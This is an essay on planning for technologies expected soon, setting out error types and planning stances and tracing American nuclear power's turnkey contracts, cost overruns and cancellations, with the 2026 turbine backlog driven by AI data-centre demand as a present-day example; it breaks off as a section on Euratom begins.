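# How institutions fared when they planned around a technology expected soon, from atomic power to AI

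## Planning for a technology that has not arrived: terms and kinds of error

Planning for an expected technology means spending money, hiring people or writing rules for a technology that does not yet work at the scale and cost that would make it matter. Governments and firms have done this repeatedly since the 1940s, first for atomic power, later for computers, genetic engineering and fibre-optic networks, and now for artificial intelligence (AI). Some prepared for technologies that arrived decades late or never, while others waited for proof and found that a competitor had already gone ahead.

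Power companies in 2026 face an unusually clear case of this problem. Noble, who manages turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body for the industry, estimates that a gas turbine ordered early in the year would on average start running in 2031. By July the manufacturer GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031 deliveries, as Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. AI data centres account for part of the rush, and nobody knows how much electricity they will use in 2031. Market analysts at S&P Global call the demand outlook behind the American boom uncertain because data centres face growing local and state resistance. A power company therefore has to choose the size and number of its turbines about five years before it can find out whether there will be a customer for the electricity.

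### Kinds of error

A timing error occurs when the change comes, but much earlier or much later than planned. Companies that invested in home banking in the early 1980s moved too early and took record write-offs; the example comes from Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, in *Strategy Under Uncertainty*, a 1997 article by three management consultants. For moving too late they cite Kenneth Olsen, president of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, who declared in 1977 that nobody had any reason to keep a computer at home. (Olsen later said the remark concerned computers that run a household, so it may be a poor guide to what the company was planning.)

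In a form error, the change arrives in a different form, or through a different technology, than planned. Burton Klein, an economist at the research organisation RAND, studied six fighter-plane projects and found that only one emerged from development with the technology and military role its planners had intended. Four of the six ended up with different engines. In *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, Klein (1962) writes that the typical system finally built differed from the one first conceived about as much as one make of car differs from another.

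A planner can also be right about a technology but wrong about its cost or the demand for it. Noble recalls that during the dot-com boom around 2000, gas turbine orders depended on a single sector. The turbines worked, but that sector's collapse left the industry with excess capacity.

These errors can occur together, but they call for different remedies. An institution whose only error was acting too early can sometimes wait for demand to catch up if its money lasts, but one that built for the wrong form of the technology just loses more money by waiting.

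### Planning stances and what they cost

A planning stance is how an institution prepares for an uncertain change. The boldest stance is early commitment, in which the institution spends or binds itself heavily before anyone has shown that the technology works at the needed scale and cost. If the forecast is right, the institution has the technology before others do, and often for less money. According to Noble, average turbine prices rose by nearly half in six months, from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt of capacity, so a company that had ordered before the rise would have saved money.

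An institution that spends money on a forecast loses most of it if the forecast is wrong. It also gives up the option to wait for better information. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a steel plant, which can only make steel. If demand for steel falls, the plant's market value falls too, and selling it to another steel company recovers little. Pindyck counts the lost option to wait as part of the cost of the plant, so a project whose expected returns only just cover its outlay is not yet worth starting if the firm is able to wait.

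An institution that waits loses little if the technology fails to appear, but if the technology does appear, it has forgone income and may find rivals established in the market. Pindyck acknowledges that some firms cannot wait, for instance where the market has room for only one.

A serious objection to treating early commitment as a plain bet on an outside event is that the bet can change the event. *Making the most of uncertainty* (Courtney, 2001) describes how the chip company Qualcomm tried to make its own technical standard the norm for mobile phones. If Qualcomm had hedged by also producing chips for a rival standard, it would have had trouble persuading partners that its own was superior. The argument holds only where the planner has real influence over the uncertain outcome. Courtney's counterexample is the retailer Circuit City, whose videodisc format failed because competing shops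 did not want to promote it and pay royalties to a rival. A power company likewise has little influence over how much computing the world will want.

Staged commitment starts with a small step and releases larger sums only when evidence arrives. Klein argued for it with figures from military development. Testing a preliminary model of a jet engine cost perhaps $5 million to $15 million and allowed much better predictions than a design study, whereas serious problems could still surface after a developer had spent $150 million. An institution that commits in stages loses the first instalment if the forecast is wrong, and some time and perhaps its place in the queue if the forecast is right.

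Developing a system in stages helps only if the developer can learn something early. Klein concedes that stages bring no benefit when the only way to find out whether a $100 million system works is to spend the whole $100 million, but he thought such cases were rare. Estimates of the completion date improved fairly continuously in seven of eight missile programmes, and in the eighth they got worse before they got better. This is a small sample from one kind of engineering, and it concerns how long a machine would take to build, which is easier to learn from tests than whether anyone will want it.

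The turbine market shows how little time a buyer can gain by committing in stages. Root reported in *GE Vernova Is Getting Cash Today for Deliveries in 2030* that Maxim Power, a Canadian electricity producer, paid a nonrefundable deposit to hold a manufacturing slot, with the price to be negotiated later. GE Vernova's competitor Siemens Energy aims to turn its reservations into firm orders within six to twelve months on average, according to S&P Global. On such terms, a buyer gets up to a year to learn more about a machine that is still several years from running.

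Parallel development means funding several rival technical routes at once because nobody knows which will work. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, built a mathematical model of the choice for the US Air Force. The case for parallel routes was clearest when the advance sought was large, when planners were quite unsure which route was best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. A rival may be ready if the planner's favourite fails, but if the favourite would have succeeded anyway, the spending on rivals served only as insurance. Parallel routes do not help an institution if the customers it expected never appear.

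A useful-either-way investment is worth making whether the expected change comes early, late or not at all. Courtney and colleagues call such investments "no-regrets moves" and give cost-cutting and research on competitors as examples. They are safe even if the forecast is wrong, but making no other investments is risky. Courtney and colleagues describe managers who, paralysed by uncertainty, turn to efficiency programmes and never decide which technologies to develop. If the forecast comes true, those managers have only a more efficient version of the old business.

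A convertible asset is built for one expected future but can be switched to another use at low cost. Hewlett-Packard used to configure its printers for each foreign market at the factory, and kept ending up with too many for one country and too few for another. It began shipping them unconfigured and finishing them at the warehouse once it had firm orders. This made each printer slightly more expensive to produce but, by Courtney's account, saved about $3 million a month on balance. The extra production cost is the premium for convertibility, and a firm with a perfect forecast would have gained nothing by paying it. How convertible a turbine is depends on who else wants power. Noble argues that present demand, unlike that of the dot-com years, also comes from industry, electrification and the retirement of old plants. If so, a turbine meant for a data centre could supply other customers.

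Any of these stances can include a trigger, which is an observable event, named in advance, that starts, tightens or loosens a planned measure. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, gives the example of a construction project whose parties agree beforehand that an environmental assessment will decide whether building goes ahead. A trigger wastes little if the forecast is wrong. If the forecast is right, the trigger works only if the response is quick enough. When equipment takes five years to arrive, a signal in 2029 comes too late for a need in 2031. Lempert and colleagues also warn that decision-makers can feign this flexibility to put off a hard choice. Naming both the event and the response beforehand makes that harder.

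### Robustness and regret

Comparing stances requires a standard that does not assume the forecast is correct. Lempert and colleagues call a strategy robust if it does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures, though it may not be the best strategy in any of them. By their measure, a robust strategy has small regret in many futures. Regret, an idea they take from the statistician L. J. Savage, is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best strategy for that future.

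Analysts sometimes express regret as a share of the best attainable result, because falling $100 short matters more when the best plan would have earned $200 than when it would have earned $1 million.

Not everybody should want robustness. Lempert and colleagues accept that a different standard suits an entrepreneur who would rather risk ruin than stay small, since such a person cares most about the few futures with enormous gains. The method can also miss form errors, because analysts can compute regret only for futures they have thought of. If the technology arrives in a form they did not list, a plan may have looked robust only because nobody tested it against what happened. Lempert and colleagues therefore prefer to include some implausible futures and risk wasting effort on them.

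### Lock-in

Lock-in means being held to an early choice because reversing it has become too costly. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models how this can happen to a whole market when technologies improve as more people adopt them. A small early lead, perhaps due to chance, attracts more adopters, and the economy can settle on a less efficient technology that ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily dislodge. The encyclopedia article *path dependence* gives railway gauge as an example. A given track width is worth more to a railway when more of its neighbours use it. In Arthur's model, expectations can strengthen lock-in, since people who foresee what others will adopt have a further reason to adopt it themselves. A widely believed forecast can therefore help entrench a technology before anyone knows whether it is the right one.

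Institutions also lock themselves in, most often through long-lived assets. Roads, buildings and power plants shape what is possible for decades, so a mistake about the next ten years keeps costing money long after everyone has recognised it.

A fixed-price contract relies on a cost estimate made when the parties know least about what they are pricing. Klein examined a dozen radar programmes, nearly all based on well-understood principles, and in ten of them development after the first full-scale test cost several times as much as everything before it. Across 22 aircraft and missile systems, early cost estimates varied more widely when the advance attempted was more ambitious. The contract formally assigns liability for such overruns but does not prevent them, and the supplier must then absorb the extra cost, default, or ask the buyer for more money.

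When developers commit to a single design, a problem with one part can force changes to the others. Klein found that three of 24 weapon projects begun after the Second World War finished with the engine first chosen for them. Developers who had designed everything around one engine had to redesign when it performed worse than expected. According to Klein, the more successful engine makers never developed an engine with only one airplane in mind, and an engine that won its competition usually went on to power many kinds of aircraft.

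### Judging a plan fairly

People who look back on a failed plan know how it turned out, which its makers did not, and that knowledge is hard to set aside. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including the odds the decision-maker had faced. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a replication with 692 people, also found outcome bias. In a related error, hindsight bias, people who know an outcome overstate how likely it looked beforehand.

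Baron and Hershey's rule is that information that becomes available only after a decision has no bearing on the quality of that decision. A plan can therefore have been the right one to make even if it shows large regret in the future that actually came. Likewise, a reckless plan that turned out well by luck was still the wrong one to make.

The rule does not excuse planners who failed to look. Courtney and colleagues distinguish what nobody could have known from what was unknown but knowable with the right analysis. Their criticism of Olsen follows this distinction. The boom in personal computers was not inevitable in 1977, but people in the industry were already discussing the possibility. Planners should be judged by what they knew, or could have learned with reasonable effort, when they committed themselves.

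Outcomes still count as evidence in two situations. If no record survives of what the planners knew, a disaster is some reason to suspect a bad decision. And in a run of similar decisions, as Baron and Hershey point out, later planners can learn about the odds from earlier results. Nobody can blame the first buyer of a new kind of reactor for not knowing how far such reactors run over budget, but the twentieth buyer has less excuse.

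It also matters whose money was at stake. A bet can be sensible for an investor who stands to profit and can bear the loss, but a poor one for a household that gets no share of the profit and has no say in the decision. Maxim Power put down its own deposit. When a regulated utility builds for data centres that never open, its household customers may have to pay, depending on what the regulator allows. S&P Global reported in August 2026 that American officials at every level had shown interest in slowing data-centre construction to keep power affordable for ordinary citizens.

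Five questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a reactor and a computer programme. What did the planners expect, and by when? What did they commit before the evidence came in? What happened? Who paid? What kept its value? People tend to skip the last question because accounts of a failed programme usually end at its cancellation, when the trained engineers and usable buildings are still there.

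## American atomic power, 1942–1985

American atomic power grew out of the Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime bomb programme. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor. In 1942 nobody had made a useful quantity of either, and the project's planners did not know which process would work, so they paid for several at once. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the project built a plant that separated uranium-235 with magnets, another that pumped uranium gas through fine barriers, and later a third that used differences in temperature. At Hanford, Washington, it built reactors to make plutonium.

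This was parallel development, but with whole factories rather than the cheap prototypes Nelson later had in mind. By 1945 none of the three uranium plants could efficiently enrich uranium for a bomb on its own, so engineers ran them in series, each enriching the output of the one before. That uranium went into the Hiroshima bomb, and plutonium from Hanford into the Nagasaki bomb. The project cost over $2 billion and employed 600,000 people at 37 sites, according to the federal judge Russell (1987) in *Florida Power & Light Company v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation*.

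An army at war could accept such a bill because it needed only kilograms of material and, unlike a power company, did not have to compete with coal on price. Some of the wartime investment kept its value. The gas method later supplied fuel for civilian reactors, but the operators shut down most of the magnets soon after the war.

### Demonstration reactors and "too cheap to meter"

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), gave it a monopoly over nuclear materials and made it responsible for civilian power as well as weapons. A 1954 law then let private companies own reactors, but nobody knew which design would suit those companies. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (Gielecki and Hewlett, 1994) counts at least 19 reactor concepts that attracted heavy investment, while Britain, France and the Euratom countries pursued their own programmes.

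From 1955 the AEC shared the cost of small demonstration reactors with electric utilities. Most of these reactors produced less than 100 megawatts, about a tenth of the output of a large reactor of the 1970s. By 1962 the AEC favoured the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool its core. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the Department of Energy, reports that this design ran more reliably and cheaply than its rivals in the AEC's trials. It also had a head start because the Navy had paid to develop it for submarines. It is hard to tell from this record whether the light-water reactor was the best design or just the one engineers had the most experience with.

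The programme worked well, up to a point, as a staged commitment. It showed that reactors could generate electricity and weeded out designs at modest cost, but it could not show what a reactor ten times larger would cost to build.

The best-known forecast of the period came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the AEC, who told science writers in 1954 that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". The speech dealt with fission, the process in ordinary reactors, and a few days later Strauss repeated the prediction when radio reporters asked about "commercial power from atomic piles". Defenders of the industry have long argued that he meant fusion, the AEC's secret long-range project, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by its historian Thomas Wellock, finds no support for this in Strauss's papers.

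But Strauss was giving a personal opinion, and had told the audience that a serious government body should not make predictions. The power industry disliked the phrase. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it a myth, because even free fuel would remove only a small part of a customer's bill. It is therefore wrong to blame the later losses on Strauss's slogan, since the people who bought reactors had not believed it.

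According to Montgomery and Quirk's *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (1978), government and industry generally agreed in the early 1960s that nuclear power would not compete with coal and oil until the 1970s. The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress had charged with promoting nuclear plants, was more hopeful. In 1962 it reported that reactors were already nearly competitive where fuel was expensive, and that they could supply half of American electricity by 2000. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a retrospective study of energy forecasts, describes the demand projection in that report as designed to sell nuclear plants.

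### How the turnkey contracts worked

Orders for reactors stopped in 1962. Electricity from small reactors was too expensive, and utilities would not take the financial risk of large ones. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy then set aside $20 million to subsidise full-size plants, and Westinghouse, one of the two main reactor manufacturers, sold two of them. After the subsidy, they cost the buyers around $180 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $110 to $160 for a coal plant.

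Westinghouse sold both under turnkey contracts. The manufacturer designed the whole plant, built it, took it through licensing and testing, and handed it over ready to run. The utility paid a price fixed at the start, plus the interest on its money during construction. If the work cost more than expected, the manufacturer paid the difference.

In December 1963, General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant for Jersey Central, a New Jersey utility, at $132 per kilowatt with no subsidy. Nuclear fuel was cheaper than coal, so at that price Oyster Creek became the first American reactor that a utility bought on economic grounds alone.

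Two assumptions supported such a price. The first was economies of scale. Wise's history of the company, *The Old GE, 1886-1986* (2024), reports that General Electric listed a 300-megawatt plant at $45.6 million and a 1,000-megawatt plant at $103 million, or $152 and $103 per kilowatt. General Electric had seen the same pattern with steam turbines, whose cost per unit of output had fallen for sixty years as they grew larger.

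The other was the learning curve. Wartime shipbuilders had noticed that each doubling of the number of ships built cut the cost of the next one by perhaps 10 to 20 percent. Montgomery and Quirk relay one account that General Electric's engineers expected to lose money on Oyster Creek but break even after building three such plants. Even if costs fell by the full 20 percent with each doubling, the second plant would cost 80 percent as much as the first and the third about 70 percent, for an average of 83 percent. General Electric could therefore break even over three plants only if the first cost no more than about a fifth above its price. A later estimate put Oyster Creek's cost at 87 percent above its price.

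Shipyards had also been repeating the same ship, whereas the reactor makers kept changing the size of their reactors. They neglected what Wise calls "dislocations of scale," the problems that appear in larger machines but not in smaller ones. General Electric had met such problems in its turbine business in 1903 and 1919. In 1963 Karl Cohen, a physical chemist and the company's most distinguished nuclear expert, suggested that it go slowly and deal with the problems at each size before moving to the next. Management, impatient for profits from its three large bets on nuclear power, jet engines and computers, went ahead. In 1966, before it had finished its first 550-megawatt turnkey plant, the company contracted to supply two 1,065-megawatt reactors to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer in a region where coal was cheap.

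Both manufacturers stopped offering turnkey plants in the United States in mid-1966, after signing contracts for about thirteen. Montgomery and Quirk compared the costs that utilities reported for these plants with an AEC consultant's estimate of what the builders had spent.

| Plants | Cost to utilities ($ million) | Estimated cost to builder ($ million) | Estimated loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
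| Oyster Creek (General Electric) | 91 | 170 | 79 |
| General Electric's six other reactors | 682 | 1,211 | 529 |
| San Onofre and Connecticut Yankee (Westinghouse) | 189 | 280 | 91 |
| Westinghouse's four other reactors | 289 | 669 | 380 |
| All thirteen | 1,251 | 2,330 | 1,079 |

Montgomery and Quirk call the losses "at best, educated guesses", partly because the same consultant's earlier estimates had been poor. A Westinghouse executive also contradicted the table, which lists a combined $91 million loss for the company on San Onofre and Connecticut Yankee. The executive said that San Onofre had made a good profit and Connecticut Yankee a modest one. But executives of the two manufacturers, in correspondence with another researcher, also indicated combined losses of about $1 billion, so the total is probably about right even if individual entries are wrong.

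The manufacturers' bet was less clearly foolish. Montgomery and Quirk point out that the causes Westinghouse gave for its overruns appeared only after 1966. Among them were construction wages, which began rising by 30 percent a year instead of 5. They see the turnkey plants as demonstration projects that the manufacturers paid for themselves, in the reasonable hope of profiting from the market the plants opened. General Electric called the programme a success because orders did follow. Cohen's advice counts only partly against this defence. Cohen foresaw trouble from growing too fast, but nobody at the company seems to have predicted the wage inflation.

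### Orders ahead of evidence

Utilities ordered seven reactors in 1965, 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. At the end of 1967, American reactors had a combined capacity of about one gigawatt, and most were small prototypes. One of the large plants then on order would have doubled that capacity.

The new contracts also shifted risk to the buyers. Six of the 1966 orders and only one of the 1967 orders were turnkey. The other buyers hired engineering firms as usual and paid whatever the plant cost, but they based their expectations on the turnkey prices, which had been low because the sellers were covering the overruns. By the time the first full-scale plants began operating, in 1968 and 1969, utilities had ordered about 70 gigawatts of capacity, according to Gillespie and colleagues. About half of the utilities that invested in reactors bought only one, so they could not apply what they learned to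 a second plant.

Some warnings were public. Philip Sporn, president of American Electric Power, suggested in 1964 that competition might have led a manufacturer to accept more cost risk in a turnkey price than it could bear repeatedly. General Electric wrote in its 1966 annual report that construction costs had risen very sharply above its estimates and that it expected further losses on the turnkey plants. The president of the National Coal Association told utilities that coal was therefore more competitive than turnkey prices implied. Coal producers had an interest in making this argument, but it was correct. Optimists still prevailed, among them Alvin Weinberg, a leading reactor scientist, who predicted in 1966 that the reactors ordered that year would produce electricity a quarter more cheaply than coal.

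The estimates for reactors ordered in 1968 show how slowly utilities learned that the plants would cost more than expected. Montgomery and Quirk tracked the average final cost that utilities expected for these plants during construction. The last column gives the number of new reactors that utilities ordered in the calendar year of each estimate.

| Date of estimate | Expected final cost of plants ordered in 1968 ($ per kilowatt) | New reactors ordered that year |
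|---|---|---|
| January 1969 | 156 | 8 |
| March 1970 | 193 | 15 |
| January 1971 | 206 | 21 |
| January 1972 | 252 | 38 |
| January 1973 | 359 | 37 |
| January 1975 | 460 | 4 |
| April 1976 | 578 | 3 |

General inflation explains little of this. Prices across the economy rose by about 54 percent between 1969 and 1976, which would have taken $156 to roughly $240. The final figure overstates the average a little, because it covers plants still under construction and the cheapest tended to finish first. Plants completed by January 1977 averaged $460 per kilowatt, still about three times the first estimate.

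A utility that ordered a reactor in 1970 could see that cost estimates had risen by about a quarter and could attribute the rise to a temporary rush of orders. The head of Westinghouse's power business did so that year, and predicted that plants would take five years from order to operation once manufacturers had cleared the backlog. By 1976, licensing and construction together took nine years. Utilities had less excuse in 1972 and 1973, when they ordered 75 reactors, more than in any other two years, while the expected cost of plants already under way climbed to more than double the first estimate.

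### Why costs rose

The first problem was shortages, because utilities had ordered more plants at once than suppliers and the AEC's staff could handle. A 1970 survey in the trade journal *Electrical World* found that labour trouble had delayed 28 plants, licensing 25, and late delivery of pressure vessels (the steel containers that hold reactor cores) 21. The AEC took about 12 months to issue a construction permit for a plant whose owner applied in 1966, and 41 months for one whose owner applied in 1970.

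Opponents of nuclear power raised objections at permit hearings, and Bupp and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 1974 that this was the main reason costs had risen faster than inflation. Montgomery and Quirk disagree about the years before 1970, since uncontested hearings also lengthened, from about 9 months for 1966 applications to 28 months for 1970 applications, though only three of the 1970 hearings were uncontested. They think opponents mattered more after 1970. In 1971 a federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the AEC had to weigh all the environmental effects of each plant, including plants already under construction. By October 1972 the ruling had delayed an estimated 48 plants.

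Delay raises a plant's cost even when the design stays the same, because the utility pays interest on everything it has already spent and buys the remaining parts and labour at higher prices. Interest grew from about 17 percent of a plant's cost to nearly 30 percent. Montgomery and Quirk estimated that ordinary construction inflation and higher interest rates alone would have raised the cost of newly finished reactors by perhaps 60 percent between 1972 and 1976. The cost actually rose by 136 percent, and the difference came from new safety and environmental requirements, longer schedules, and shortages of labour and materials specific to nuclear work.

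Larger reactors took longer to build. Gillespie and colleagues cite a government analysis which found that they would otherwise have been cheaper per kilowatt, but the extra time made them more expensive on balance. Cohen had feared something close to this. Gillespie and colleagues do not think the data can show how much regulation, inexperience and complexity each contributed. These causes overlap, because regulators have more questions about a design that nobody has built before.

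Finished reactors also produced less electricity than their buyers had expected. Cost comparisons were usually based on reactors producing 80 percent of their theoretical maximum annual output, but from 1973 to 1987 the national average exceeded 60 percent in only two years. At 60 percent, the construction cost per unit of electricity is a third higher than at 80 percent.

### The forecast for 2000

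In 1972 the AEC estimated that the United States would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. Actual capacity in 2000 was about 98 gigawatts, less than an eighth of the low estimate.

Much of the error lay in demand. Before 1973, American energy use had grown in step with the economy for decades, and forecasters extended the line. The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo put total energy use in 2000 at 201 exajoules, a unit for very large amounts of energy, and the actual figure was 103. Chauncey Starr, a prominent energy analyst, extrapolated another trend to predict that electricity would take half of all energy by 2000; it took a third. Together the two forecasts imply about three times as much energy going into power stations as the country really used. The AEC's hope in 1962 had been for reactors to supply half of the nation's electricity, and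 they came to supply about a fifth. Errors of three and two and a half multiply to more than seven, which is most of the way to eight. (The sum is rough, since it combines forecasts that different people made in different years.)

Slow demand affected individual plants as well as the national total. When growth in electricity use dropped in 1974, after energy prices rose and during a recession, utilities with half-built reactors faced years of interest payments on capacity they no longer needed. *Electrical World* estimated that 36 percent of the reactors under construction were delayed that year, mostly because the utilities chose to slow down.

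Craig and colleagues found that actual energy use in 2000 was at the very bottom of the range of dozens of projections from the 1970s. One team got the oil and electricity prices of 2000 about right but still overestimated consumption by more than 60 percent, because its model did not allow for the economy to become more efficient. In 1963, the research institute Resources for the Future had made a more moderate forecast of 141 exajoules for 2000. Energy use grew faster than that forecast through the 1960s, so in 1972 it looked too low. It turned out nearly right for 1980 because it had missed both the fast growth of the first decade and the slowdown of the second, and the two errors offset each other.

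Amory Lovins, a critic of nuclear power, came closest on total energy use with a 1976 scenario in which the country turned to efficiency and renewable energy. But the scenario got the mix of sources badly wrong. It had renewables supplying 26 percent of energy in 2000 and nuclear power none, when in fact renewables supplied 7 percent and about a hundred reactors were running. An investor who followed Lovins would have avoided the timing error on reactors but made a form error about what would replace them.

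In the late 1970s, California's energy planners noticed that nearly every household in the Sacramento Valley already had an air conditioner. They concluded, correctly, that air conditioning would cause little further growth in electricity demand. This reasoning required little foresight, only a count of air conditioners that any utility could have made. The analysis came too late to affect the reactor orders of 1972 and 1973.

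### Westinghouse's fuel contracts

To win reactor sales, Westinghouse also promised fuel at fixed prices. According to *Uranium Industry 1976 and Its Problems*, the company told 27 utilities in 1975 that it did not have the uranium it had agreed to sell them over the next twenty years, which came to at least 65 million pounds. Market prices had risen so far above the contract prices that Westinghouse argued the law should excuse it. Each $10 increase in the price per pound added $650 million to the loss on 65 million pounds, more than the company's estimated loss on all its turnkey plants.

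General Electric also sold fuel at fixed prices, though less of it, and covered its promises by buying uranium in advance, which Westinghouse mostly did not do. Both companies faced the same market with the same information, so the forecast alone does not explain the difference in their exposure. The trade journal Power Magazine partly blames the AEC, whose rush for bomb material had distorted the uranium market and made irrational supply contracts common. That distortion also gave sellers a reason to cover their promises.

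Westinghouse made a second open-ended promise about spent fuel. Its 1966 contract with Florida Power & Light, for reactors at Turkey Point, let the utility choose who would dispose of the first ten years' spent fuel. The utility chose Westinghouse, which had to take the fuel away and "dispose of it as Westinghouse sees fit". At the time, the industry expected to reprocess spent fuel rather than treat it as waste, dissolving it to recover uranium and plutonium for new fuel. Proponents of reprocessing hoped to do this at a profit, according to the trial judge's ruling in the dispute, *Florida Power and Light Co. v. Westinghouse Elec* (Merhige, 1984).

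The expectation had a solid basis. In 1957 the AEC had promised to reprocess utilities' fuel itself if no company would do so on reasonable terms, and a commercial plant at West Valley, New York, had begun full-scale work about a month before the two companies signed. But West Valley's owner abandoned the business in the early 1970s as safety rules tightened. A second company, which was building a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, had signed a letter of intent with Westinghouse in 1970 but refused to sign the contract in 1974, saying its costs had risen fourfold. In 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely, out of concern that plutonium would spread and help other countries make weapons.

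By 1984 storing and disposing of the Turkey Point fuel looked likely to cost almost $100 million, including $70 million for a place in a government repository that did not yet exist. The court had at first feared that the reactors would have to close if the pools at the site filled up, and that replacement power would cost half a million dollars a day. Engineers avoided a shutdown by packing the fuel more tightly in the existing pools.

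The judges weighed Westinghouse's conduct differently. Merhige held the company partly responsible for its difficulty because it had made "less than zealous" efforts to secure a facility in the early 1970s. Russell, writing for the appeal court, stressed that in the 1960s both government and industry had accepted reprocessing as the only practical method. The two views are compatible, because Westinghouse had good reason in 1966 to expect reprocessing, but it guaranteed a service it had not yet secured and then depended for years on an unsigned contract.

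General Electric again fared better, this time because it could put its reprocessing plant at Morris, Illinois, to another use. The plant proved uneconomic before it reprocessed any fuel, and the company converted it to store customers' spent fuel.

### Cancellations and what kept its value

Utilities cancelled more reactors than they ordered in both 1975 and 1976. The last order came in 1978, and utilities never completed any reactor ordered after 1973. The Office of Technology Assessment (1984), in *Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad*, counted 35 gigawatts of partly built reactors that their owners had abandoned. That is more than a third of the nuclear capacity operating in the country in 2000.

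The worst public failure was in Washington State. In the 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of publicly owned utilities, started building five reactors because it expected demand in the Pacific Northwest to keep growing quickly. Only one of them ever ran. The system cancelled two in January 1982. Local utilities had promised to pay for these two whether or not they produced electricity, but in June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that Washington's public utilities had no authority to make that promise. That summer the system defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history, and bondholders lost most of that money. A federal agency had backed the bonds for the other two unfinished reactors and recovered the cost through its rates, so electricity customers kept paying for them.

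Ordinary equipment from abandoned sites found other buyers. At Phipps Bend in Tennessee, auctioneers offered pumps, valves, pipe, welding machines and nearly three million feet of copper cable, which had cost about $50 million, with no minimum price. Specialised nuclear parts were harder to sell. One supplier told the Office of Technology Assessment that a $300 valve sold for $4,000 with nuclear certification, and most of that difference paid for paperwork that only a nuclear customer needed. Suppliers could expect to keep making nuclear products that closely resembled their other products, but many suppliers with separate nuclear factories closed or mothballed those factories.

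Completed reactors were the most valuable legacy of this period. The reactors at Turkey Point saved their owner and its customers considerable sums on fuel, according to Russell. By 1993, the country's 109 reactors produced 21 percent of its electricity.

Utilities could also meet part of their needs with gas turbines, which were small and quick to install. General Electric had nearly dropped its gas turbines several times, since they could not burn coal and the company designed each one to order. In the 1950s it built 25 identical turbines for railway locomotives, but the locomotives were too expensive to compete with diesels. After a blackout in the north-eastern United States in 1965, utilities wanted extra capacity quickly, and Charlie Elston, who managed the turbine business, realised that a standard package based on the locomotive model would meet the need. By the 1970s these packages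 produced 50 megawatts or more.

A utility that bought a gas turbine committed itself to a twentieth of the generating capacity of a large reactor and could wait to see how demand developed before buying another. But gas turbines burned oil or gas, so they suited the few hours a day when demand peaked and could not replace a reactor that ran around the clock. They were also quick to obtain only when the manufacturer could spare the production capacity. In 2026, some power companies face a five-year wait for the modern descendants of these turbines.

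### Were the utilities unreasonable?

Montgomery and Quirk think many of the decisions to buy reactors were reasonable given the information available at the time. Coal power was also becoming more expensive. By 1966 the cost of building coal plants was rising by 15 percent or more a year, and a 1969 safety law raised the cost of mining. In 1974 the price of coal for immediate delivery quadrupled, and some suppliers diverted coal promised to utilities under long-term contracts. Owning a reactor gave a utility some protection against these problems. Air-pollution rules were also making coal plants harder to site and more expensive to equip.

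The early results favored nuclear power. In 1974, electricity from nuclear plants that had opened the year before had an average total cost of 1.46 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1.84 cents for coal plants of the same age. The gap was much smaller for plants that had opened in 1972, at 1.25 cents for nuclear and 1.34 for coal. So a utility that misjudged a reactor's cost by a factor of two could still have chosen the cheaper plant, because it had also misjudged the cost of coal power.

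The comparison makes nuclear power look somewhat better than it was. It covers only the few reactors that utilities had finished by 1973, which were among the cheapest, and leaves out the cost of any electricity their owners had to buy while construction ran late. It therefore supports the decisions to buy reactors in 1966 and 1967 better than those made in 1972 and 1973, which led to reactors that opened much later and cost far more.

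One of the motives that Montgomery and Quirk list also made sense only for the utility. Regulators let a power company earn a return on its investment, so an expensive plant raised its permitted profit, and it could usually pass cost increases on to its customers, who had no say in the purchase. This protection had limits. In 1973 regulators refused Georgia's utility a rate increase, and it postponed two reactors.

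Utilities also interpreted the evidence differently. In 1972 several companies that had planned to build nuclear plants chose coal instead, citing rising costs and construction delays. One of them was Florida Power & Light, which had by then been building its own reactors at Turkey Point for six years.

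## European reactor programmes and supersonic aircraft, 1955–1990

In Western Europe, governments made most of the large decisions about nuclear power, and their main worry was oil. In 1956 the Suez Crisis interrupted oil deliveries from the Middle East. Six countries (France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) were then negotiating a European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, alongside a common market. According to Deschamps's *Euratom*, the crisis led France to make concessions on the common market and West Germany to soften its line on Euratom. The six also asked three senior officials, later nicknamed the Three Wise Men, how much nuclear electricity their countries could produce and how soon.

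### The Euratom target

*A Target for Euratom* (Armand, Etzel and Giordani, 1957) recommended that the six Euratom countries install 15 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by the end of 1967. They already imported fuel equivalent to 100 million tons of coal a year, nearly a quarter of their energy. The report projected that without nuclear power, imports would double by 1967, to a third of all energy, and the annual import bill would rise from $2 billion to $4 billion.

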